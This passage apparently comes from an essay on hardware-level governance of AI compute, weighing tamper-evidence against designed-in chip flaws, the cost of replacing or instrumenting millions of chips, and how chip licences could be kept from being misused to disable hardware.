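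The security objection is more serious, since the owner of the chips has a motive and plenty of time to tamper with them. Hardware security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features on its own and AMD's products. A state might also make its own chips with a hidden flaw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* answers that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections. That helps when inspectors visit regularly, but not if the flaw was designed into the chip. For that case, Baker and colleagues prefer separate devices that both sides have examined.

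The cost depends mainly on whether existing chips can stay in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise measurement might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be far cheaper but less precise. Whistleblower programmes cost little by comparison, and a government could start one while engineers are still working on the hardware.

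Limits built into chips, like Foster's proposed licences, raise the objection that whoever can authorise a chip can also disable it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting the verifier see each licence but not refuse it. Shavit's fingerprints do not give anyone the power to disable a chip, since they only record what it has done.
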